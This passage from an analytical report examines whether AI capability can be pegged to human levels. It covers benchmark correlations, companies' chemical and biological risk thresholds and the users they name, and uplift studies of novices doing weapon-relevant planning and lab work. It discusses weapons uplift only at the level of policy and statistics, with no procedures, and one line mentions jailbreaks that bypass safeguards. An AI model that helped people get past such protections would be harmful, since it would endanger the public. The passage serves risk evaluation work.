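| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | 6% |

For example, human reviewers noticed when a report rejected a hypothesis and then gave a conclusion that the result did not support. When a model fitted badly, they could often say which structural change would fix it, while the AI reviewers reported only the bad fit.

A supervisor would struggle to give these AI reviewers one level, since they read code more thoroughly than the students but judged arguments less well. However, the comparison group was students on one course, the AI reviewers all used one model, and stronger models have since appeared. AI also sorted the findings into matches and misses. When the researchers checked the matches, they judged 75% clearly right, 7.4% wrong and the rest open to dispute. Some of the faults that only AI reported may not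 have been real, and Lee and colleagues call them plausible errors. The study is good evidence that AI and student reviewers differ, but weaker evidence about how much either adds.

Romero and colleagues rate abilities by the share of the world's population that could meet a given demand, and they also find that current AI ranks higher on knowledge than on its other abilities. Their scales rely on an AI model to extrapolate from the people tested to everyone else, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the other evidence.

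### Why scores that rise together do not supply a human level

Someone could accept all this evidence and still object that AI models aren't very uneven. Their scores on different tests rise together, much as people's do, so one number might summarise them well enough.

Solid data support this objection. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between AI benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu analysed 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks and found a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A single common factor, a hidden quantity that raises or lowers all the scores together, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that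 the benchmarks shared.

Epoch AI builds on this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of one half.

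The index is useful for comparing models because one number captures most of the difference between them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, compared the index with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The correlation across 53 models was 0.93, so the index reflects something that users notice. Zhu also hid the scores on tests that imitate paid professional work, one test at a time, and predicted them from the other tests. A simple average explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81% with the statistical methods that fitted best, but did worse than the average with other methods.

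It does not follow that the number corresponds to a human level. These invented scores show why.

| | Science exam | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2023 | 40 | 2 |
| Model from 2024 | 60 | 5 |
| Model from 2025 | 85 | 10 |
| Average specialist | 70 | 80 |

The three models rank in the same order on the exam and the puzzles, so the rank correlation between the two tests is perfect. The newest model nevertheless scores above the specialist on the exam and far below on the puzzles. Adding 75 points to every model's puzzle score would leave the correlation unchanged but put the newest model above the specialist on both. A correlation among models shows only whether their scores move together, so it can't show how those scores compare with people's.

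The formula behind the index has the same limitation. It gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all test-takers. If two benchmarks separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, and one test-taker is expected to score higher on the exam than on the puzzles, the formula predicts the same for everyone. In 2025, AI models scored higher on the exam and most people scored higher on the puzzles, so no single pair of difficulties could describe both groups.

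The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* when it tried to add people to the scale. It collected published human scores and entered groups of people into the calculation as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person came out as more capable than people with doctorates. This was partly due to missing data, since ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, while the specialists had taken the difficult science tests. The lab then filled some gaps by assuming that specialists would get full marks on tests where ordinary people scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average person, whose score still seemed too high.

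For its main result, the lab removed the eight benchmarks whose difficulty differs most between people and AI, including ARC-AGI. The human groups then fell into the expected order, and specialists with doctorates scored 2.54, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lab says this applies only to technical and scientific tests. The level is meaningful within that limit, but the lab got it by leaving out the tests on which the model would have looked least like a specialist.

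Epoch AI does not claim that its index measures human levels. *Frontier Lag* notes that two AI models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls a value on the index an abstract number when taken alone. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine how much difference a given number of points represents. A 15-point rise on the index therefore does not correspond to a known distance on a human scale.

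The common factor among models may also reflect release date rather than shared ability, since newer models have more training and better data and so do better on almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability rise together among children because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the common factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of this drop is very uncertain with so few models. Release date also tracks real progress, so the adjustment doesn't separate true improvement from coincidence.

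Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why models' scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, smaller pattern, where Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at operating software and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

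If abilities are separate, a developer could make a model very good at one dangerous task without raising its general score much, so an index of general capability would give little warning. If they depend on one underlying ability, a high general score would be a reason to expect dangerous skills before anyone tested for them. The evidence doesn't yet show which explanation is right, so safety testers can't rely on the index alone.

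### How danger depends on the user

A single level can hide which of two systems is more dangerous, as systems A and B from the earlier example show. Suppose the three steps belong to a harmful task, all three must succeed, and success at one step doesn't change the chances at another. The chance of finishing is then the product of the three probabilities. Working alone, A finishes 18% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2) and B finishes 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). B looks almost twice as dangerous, even though both average 0.7.

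Suppose a person succeeds at the steps with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, as might a skilled technician who can carry out the work but can't design it. Alone, the technician finishes about 3% of the time. If each step goes to whichever of the two is better at it, the technician and A succeed at the steps with probability 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, and finish 81% of the time. With B, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and the pair finishes 44% of the time, so A is now much more dangerous than B.

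A different user reverses the order again. Take a theorist who succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Who attempts the task | Without AI | With system A | With system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | | 18% | 34% |
| Technician (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 3% | 81% | 44% |
| Theorist (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 8% | 18% | 57% |

A is bad at the tasks the theorist needs help with, and its strengths are in tasks the theorist can already do. It raises the theorist's chance of success from 8% to 18%, while B raises it to 57%. Which system is more dangerous therefore depends on who uses it.

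No single level can show that A is more useful to the technician and B is more useful to the theorist, whichever rule produced it. A level must rank A above B, below B or equal to B, and each of these is wrong for at least one of the two users. A tester needs each system's score on each step and some idea of which steps the likely users can't do themselves.

The example assumes that the technician always knows whether to trust the system or do the step personally. If the technician chose at random at each step, the chance of finishing would fall to 18% with A and 16% with B, and A's large advantage would almost disappear. A technician who accepted everything A produced would do no better than A alone.

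Real users fall somewhere between these extremes. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and conclude that simply combining the two often produces worse results than the stronger partner alone. They say such teams fail mainly because people accept the AI's answers uncritically. Most of the experiments predate current AI models and used much simpler systems, so the size of the effect may have changed. Physical tasks could also make it easier to divide the work, since the technician must do the laboratory work in any case.

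The other assumption is that the steps are independent. In practice, a poor design at the first step might ruin the later ones, or a good attempt might go well throughout. In the extreme case, attempts that succeed at a harder step always succeed at the easier ones too, so the chance of finishing equals the chance of succeeding at the hardest step. A alone would then finish 20% of the time and B 70%, while the technician would finish 90% of the time with A and 70% with B. The percentages change considerably, but B is still more dangerous alone and A is still more dangerous with the technician.

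The calculation also allows only one try at each step. If the technician could recognise each failure and had three tries at every step, the chance of finishing would be nearly 100% with A and about 95% with B. The difference between the systems would then matter much less, and both would be far more dangerous than the one-try calculation suggests.

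## Risk thresholds that name a novice, a science graduate or an expert

The companies that build the strongest AI systems usually specify a type of user in their safety policies, because a system's danger depends on who uses it. Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons mostly cover any model that would help that type of user towards a weapon significantly more than other tools would.

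The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but is a poor guide to danger. A numerical limit on risk applies to the danger directly, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. A capability threshold that describes an ability and the person it would help is a compromise between the two.

### The wordings of May 2025

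The Forum's May 2025 collection covers six companies. Anthropic referred to people with "basic STEM backgrounds", and OpenAI defined a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Google DeepMind referred to a "low-resourced actor", Meta to small cells with low or moderate skill, and Amazon to anyone who was not a subject-matter expert. Microsoft named several kinds of user, including an expert with "Ph.D.-level education in related fields".

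These phrases cover different people. A software engineer has a STEM background, but may not have a "relevant" one in OpenAI's sense. Google's phrase is about resources rather than knowledge, so it covers a virologist without a laboratory and arguably leaves out a rich person who never studied science.

The thresholds also differed in the kind of help they covered. OpenAI's covered a model that enabled novices to create a known threat, and Anthropic's covered significant help with obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon. Microsoft's required help with both developing and delivering the weapon, and Amazon's required that the person could "reliably produce and deploy" it. A model that helped a novice make a poison but not spread it could therefore cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but not Microsoft's or Amazon's.

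Anthropic was the most specific about the attackers' circumstances. It assumed they had funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start, and it compared their results with what they could do using online resources available in 2023.

### What changed by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and Meta have since rewritten their thresholds. The newer wordings below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April; and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The OpenAI wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI still used its High and Critical levels when it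 released a biology model on 30 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

The table gives the May 2025 wording for Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's baseline comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

| Developer and date | Person named | Help that counts | Baseline |
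|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Doing the work of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |
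| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without people | None stated |
| Google, April 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm at a severe scale | Tools without generative AI |
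| Meta, version 2, known medium-impact weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough scientific capability for complex laboratory work, or for making a weak attack worse | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Meta, version 2, high-impact weapons | Highly skilled groups with ample resources | Producing known agents at scale, upgrading weaker ones, or developing new ones faster | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
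| Microsoft, May 2025 | An expert, a medium-skilled person or a low-skilled person | Depends on the person and the weapon | Tools now available, including downloadable AI models |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Anyone who is not a subject-matter expert | Expert-level interactive instruction that lets them reliably make and use a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |

Anthropic's lower threshold now gives a degree as an example, which makes the person it describes easier to identify. But its wording no longer includes the year of preparation, the funding, the 2023 baseline, or radiological and nuclear weapons.

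The upper threshold changed more. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that would substantially help state weapons programmes of moderate means. The current version, revised in May 2026, covers models that could stand in for scarce human experts, of whom Anthropic suggests there are hundreds. Its example of a team that might use such a model has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. The threshold therefore has two credential yardsticks, one for the team using the model and one for the model itself, which is compared with the experts it could replace.

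Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Since February 2026 the company has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow on its own.

Google changed "low-resourced actor" to "low to medium resourced actors", which covers more people, and replaced its earlier reference to a mass casualty event with "expected harm". Meta now lists abilities that would make a model useful to unskilled attackers, including "PhD level proficiency" in the relevant specialty and summarising technical material so that non-experts can follow it.

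### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Several of these policies pair a novice with a known weapon and an expert with a new one. Scientists have already described known agents, so what a novice lacks is mainly skill and materials. A trained expert may need little help with those and could gain more from a model that speeds up original research. Microsoft's 2025 scheme also covers some combinations in between:

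| User | Known threat | New threat | Highly dangerous new threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a doctorate in a related field | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium-skilled person, such as one with a STEM education | High | No level | No level |
| Low-skilled person | Critical | No level | No level |

The rating rises when the same known threat is paired with a less trained user, or when the same expert is paired with a newer and more dangerous threat.

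The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only that measuring help to low-skilled people is important. In May 2025 neither Amazon nor Google had a threshold for experts, and Google's April 2026 version still has none. The Forum doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that help to experts is harder to measure, because experts would achieve part of the result anyway and nobody can safely test whether a new weapon works.

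Help to experts is also hard to separate from ordinary science. The Forum gives the example of a model that lets a trained biologist design gene-editing experiments more efficiently, which becomes dangerous if the result is a new pathogen. Drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna, which are customers for OpenAI's biology models, want the same efficiency for their own research. A threshold that any significant help to experts could cross would cover much of what these customers pay for.

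### Why the number of people matters

Ranking users by training lets a developer take account of how many there are. For any group, over some period:

expected events = number of people at that level × share who intend harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose there are 1,000,000 science graduates and 10,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group intends mass harm. Suppose also that an AI model raises a graduate's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a specialist's from 10% to 30%. All these numbers are invented.

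| | Graduates | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected number who intend harm | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 30% |
| Expected events without the model | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected events with the model | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Events added by the model | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Without the model, graduates and specialists cause the same expected number of events, because the graduates' greater number offsets their lower chance of success. The model raises a specialist's chance by 20 percentage points and a graduate's by less than one, but it adds 4.5 times as many expected events among graduates as among specialists.

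Anthropic's explanation of its former lower threshold also relied on how many people might use the model without its protections. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that the safeguards for that threshold need not stop thefts by sophisticated insiders, because a widely shared trick for bypassing the protections would be more likely than a theft to lead to large numbers of people using the model without them.

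Counting events treats them all as equally bad, though a new agent might spread before anyone had a test or a vaccine for it. If the specialists' event is ten times as harmful as the graduates', the model adds 0.02 units of harm through specialists and 0.009 through graduates, so the order reverses. The same happens whenever the specialists' event is more than 4.5 times as harmful, or if specialists are more than 4.5 times as likely as graduates to intend harm. Mass attacks are so rare that the share of people who intend them is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

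The graduates' chance of success is hard to measure too. If it is 1%, a trial with 100 graduates has a 37% chance of producing no successes, which is much the same result as a useless model would produce.

Anthropic's newer threshold for new weapons needs a different calculation, because the main obstacle there is recruiting specialists. Suppose that two well-funded groups want such a weapon, and that each has a 1% chance of recruiting the specialist it needs and a 20% chance of succeeding if it does. The expected number of successes is 2 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.004. A model that fully replaced the specialist would raise this to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, a hundredfold increase, even if it didn't help graduates at all.

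The user's training matters less as the system does more of the work itself. The second half of OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that needs no human help, so the relevant group is everyone who can start it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for computer security in September 2026. It describes that level without naming any kind of user. To reach the level, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

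### The tools used for comparison

Developers measure uplift against different tools. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023 for its lower threshold in the May 2025 version of its policy, and now uses the AI models available in 2023 for its upper threshold. Other developers have compared their models with whatever tools are currently available.

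Whether any model ever crosses the threshold can depend on whether models are compared with current tools or with those of a fixed starting year. Suppose 10% of novices can write a workable procedure with the tools of the starting year. Each year a new model adds 8 percentage points, and by the next year everyone has a tool as good as that model. After four models, 42% of novices succeed. If a developer treats a gain of 10 points as significant, no model crosses the threshold when compared with current tools, because each adds only 8. When compared with the starting year, the second model crosses it with a gain of 16 points.

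In its June 2025 paper the Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". Measuring against a fixed year prevents it, but causes a different problem as search tools improve. Suppose better search engines alone raise novices' success from 10% to 30%, and a new model also gets them to 30%. Compared with the starting year's tools, the model adds 20 points and crosses the threshold, yet novices would be just as capable without it. Every model at least as good as search would then cross the threshold, so it would no longer help to tell a dangerous release from a harmless one.

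A baseline fixed at a particular year still correctly shows that novices have become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such an increase may call for a response from society as a whole, and a company's release decision is a poor way to provide one.

Google and Meta now use a third baseline, existing tools without generative AI. Improvements in ordinary search therefore don't raise a model's measured uplift, and the availability of earlier AI models doesn't lower it. This is a considerable change for Meta. In June 2025 the Forum described Meta's baseline as including other companies' leading models, so a model that only matched a rival's would have shown no uplift.

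None of these baselines is easy to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers can block AI tools for a comparison group, but they can't easily remove everything that people, or AI systems, have published since 2021.

A strict baseline for measuring ability also doesn't guarantee strict safeguards. As the Forum describes it, OpenAI's policy lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, confirm that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google likewise considers what other public models can already do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

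### What counts as significant help

All the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed describe a model's help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum accepts that developers must judge for themselves how much help that means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High level for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the invented case above, with one graduate who intends harm, the first reading gives 0.0001 additional events and the second gives nearly one, almost ten thousand times as many.

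Even an agreed number for "significant" would have to specify whether it was a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The hypothetical model multiplied the graduates' chance of success by ten and the specialists' by three, so the graduates gained more as a ratio, but the specialists gained more in percentage points.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" comes closer to describing what matters, but someone still has to decide what is severe and estimate the harm. Developers could instead publish a numerical threshold, such as the share of trained novices who complete a task. The number would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept to it.

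In practice, developers often rely on tests of the model alone to decide whether it has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Some of its suggested indicators are very demanding, such as expert-level reasoning that includes predicting the results of unpublished experiments. A novice copying a known weapon would hardly need that ability.

The way a test is scored can affect whether a model passes a risk threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026, got 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, just below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Infobae is the same underlying model but refuses more questions, got 63.3%. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for abilities that safety training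 may hide. That raised GPT-Rosalind-6 to 85.0%. With this adjustment, it passed the mark in three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High. The company cautions that the tests don't fully measure a model's ability to cause biological harm.

OpenAI has responded to such uncertainty by acting early. *ChatGPT agent*, the company's safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can operate other software, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. Such caution makes a vague threshold much safer, but it depends on the company being willing to accept the burden of the safeguards each time.

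### Degrees as a stand-in for skill and money

A developer can learn little from a person's degree about whether they could make a weapon. People with an undergraduate STEM degree include mathematicians who have never held a pipette and microbiologists who grow bacteria every week. Someone without a degree may have worked as a laboratory technician for ten years. In the earlier three-step example, the technician and the theorist could hold the same degree, yet the same AI system helped one far more than the other.

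Money, equipment and time matter as well. A graduate with a rented laboratory and a year to spare is much more dangerous than one with a laptop and free evenings, and Anthropic's present lower threshold doesn't distinguish them. Meta's "small cells" could also include a group in which one member has the knowledge and another the practical skill, so no single member's education shows what the group can do.

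Credentials are easy to use in risk thresholds. A tester can recruit 50 people with biology degrees, and governments count how many people hold one. Nobody counts "low to medium resourced actors", so Google has to define them through its own "reference scenarios", which outsiders can't check from the phrase alone.

A better threshold would probably keep the degree and add the circumstances that affect success, as Anthropic's May 2025 version did with time and funding. It could sensibly include laboratory experience too. Each added condition makes a threshold easier to test, but also makes it easier for a company to argue that a worrying result came from someone the threshold doesn't cover.

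### Warning levels below the main threshold

If a policy has only one threshold for novices, it formally requires no action on a model just below that threshold, however fast earlier models improved. In the invented case, suppose a developer must act once a graduate's chance of success reaches 1%. A model that raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.9% would multiply the expected events among graduates by nine without triggering any safeguard.

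Google has added two kinds of lower threshold. An alert threshold sits slightly below the main one, and a model that reaches it gets a closer assessment because its successor might cross the main threshold before Google's next full assessment. The Tracked Capability Level, introduced in April 2026, covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. For a model at the main threshold, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

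The Tracked Capability Level is a warning about smaller attacks by the same people. Under Microsoft's 2025 scheme, the warning could instead be based on the user, since a model that gives a trained expert some help with a known threat already rates as Medium. This works if models become useful to experts before they become useful to beginners. The reverse may happen, since good explanations of textbook methods help beginners but add nothing for someone with a doctorate. A model could then reach Critical without ever having rated as Medium.

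Adding levels creates more work, because each needs its own tests and its own judgement about what counts as significant. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, partly because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its 2026 policy nevertheless suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible for AI systems that automate AI research. The same reasoning applies to biology, because the change from a harmless model to one that helps novices build weapons is unlikely to happen in a single release.

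## Whether expert-level answers make non-experts more capable

A developer that tests only its model has to assume that expert-level answers make users more capable. Researchers can check this with an uplift study, which compares how people with an AI system and people with only the internet do on the same tasks. So far, non-experts with AI have outscored specialists on written questions, but in the largest laboratory trial they completed the main tasks no more often than people without it.

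### Amazon's study of written plans

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) turned the wording of several companies' safety policies into testable criteria. Most of them worked at Amazon, and they tested an unreleased Amazon model.

Amazon's threshold concerns people who are not subject-matter experts, which covers almost everyone. The study narrows this group to people with a little scientific training, and sets a minimum and maximum level of training for each kind of weapon.

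| Kind of weapon | Least education allowed | Most education allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in biology or a related field |
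| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in physics or a related field, with some coursework on radiation or nuclear science |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

The floor exists because someone with no training could not act on technical instructions. One argument for the ceiling is that skilled people could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect, but this is unconvincing because a comparison group of equally skilled people would cancel out what they already knew. The better argument is that most safety policies are concerned with whether a model newly enables people who weren't a threat before. Even so, the ceiling excludes anyone who has finished a biology degree, while Anthropic's lower threshold gives an undergraduate science degree as its example. A result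 for Amazon's non-experts therefore doesn't settle whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold.

Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams, although the group sizes it lists add up to 531. Each team wrote a plan for an invented attacker in a fixed scenario. One group had only the internet for six hours, then returned on another day and revised its plans with the model for four hours. Another group had only the internet and did not return. A third used the model from the start. This design let Amazon measure how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an old one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

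Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which teams had used the model. Some judged the science, which required a doctorate or near-doctorate in the field, weapons expertise, or decades of work with nuclear reactors. Others judged whether an attacker could carry out the plan undetected. At least two specialists of each kind graded every plan, and another joined when their grades differed widely.

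In the study, instruction counts as "expert-level" if it is as accurate, clear and deep as that of a teacher who has a relevant PhD and experience explaining technical subjects to non-experts. The graders used a four-point scale that ranks a PhD student or teaching assistant one step below this teacher. The model passed if at least 10% of the rated items reached the teacher's level.

To meet the separate criterion of material uplift, teams with the model had to score higher on at least one measure of a plan's quality, both when writing a plan and when revising one. The difference in each task had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range.

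| Kind of weapon | Items at expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model easily passed the 10% mark for all four kinds of weapon. It would have missed a 50% mark for two of them, but that mark would still not have predicted uplift, because the chemical and radiological shares are almost identical and only the radiological plans met the criterion. Revising the chemical plans with the model improved their practical side but not their science, so they came close to the criterion without meeting it.

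The study's graders applied the expert-level scale only to work done with the model, so nobody knows how many of the internet-only plans would also have reached the teacher's level. The study also describes the rated items as plans in one place and as conversations with the model in another. If they were plans, the ratings partly reflect the people who wrote them.

The study also compared the graders' estimates of success with the record of past plots, and the results depended heavily on the pass mark. The mark for delivering a weapon was 7% for radiological plans, because 3 of 42 recorded plots had got that far, and 26% for biological plans. The radiological plans passed with an average estimate of 23%, which would have been too low to pass the biological mark.

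Amazon chose all the pass marks, some after discussion with its specialists, and it has an interest in where they fall. It also required the model to exceed every criterion before it would declare uplift overall, which makes that finding harder to reach. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders could only guess whether the plans would have worked. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters. It reports that the changed model no longer exceeded the marks, but it ran the retest itself.

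### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory trials avoid guesswork by having people do the work. By early 2025, AI had outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions, but it was unclear whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work, according to a post by a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The researcher helped run a trial to find out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' practical experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. After four hours of training in using AI, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped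 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Together, the five tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

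Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with anything from a much lower success rate with AI to one more than two and a half times as high.

The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

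Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices complete all three without AI, this estimate implies that 8.7% would with it, with an interval from about 5% to 16%.

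AI seemed to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of the AI group got through. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. With several tasks and several ways of counting, one significant result could easily be luck, but a small real benefit seems more likely because the AI group was ahead so consistently.

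### Studies that found larger gains

Non-experts with AI did much better when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could code, and each typically did one programming task, either with or without AI.

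Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the results on the written questions depend on just ten novices.

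AI models working alone often did even better. On a test of molecular biology they scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI and 32.5% for experts. Novices therefore didn't draw out everything the models could do. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%. This result is less reliable because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

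The UK AI Security Institute also found a large gain in writing. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The news site Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely" in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which would be right only if success were rare. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply 34% with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The headline also extends a result about writing instructions to doing laboratory work, the step that proved so difficult in Hong's trial.

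The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence about that step. In its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no figures for this and doesn't say how many novices would have succeeded without AI. Novices who used AI more may also have been more determined, so this link doesn't show that AI caused their success. Hong and colleagues found no link between AI use and success in the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check.

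*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without.

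This is very weak evidence. Even if AI made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the AI group by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to show much difference.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Work | AI models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
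| Gupta and colleagues | 527 teams, most with a little relevant science | Written plans, one or two days | Amazon model before release | Material uplift for one of four kinds of weapon |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Laboratory tasks, eight weeks | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming | Mostly first half of 2025 | Accuracy over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
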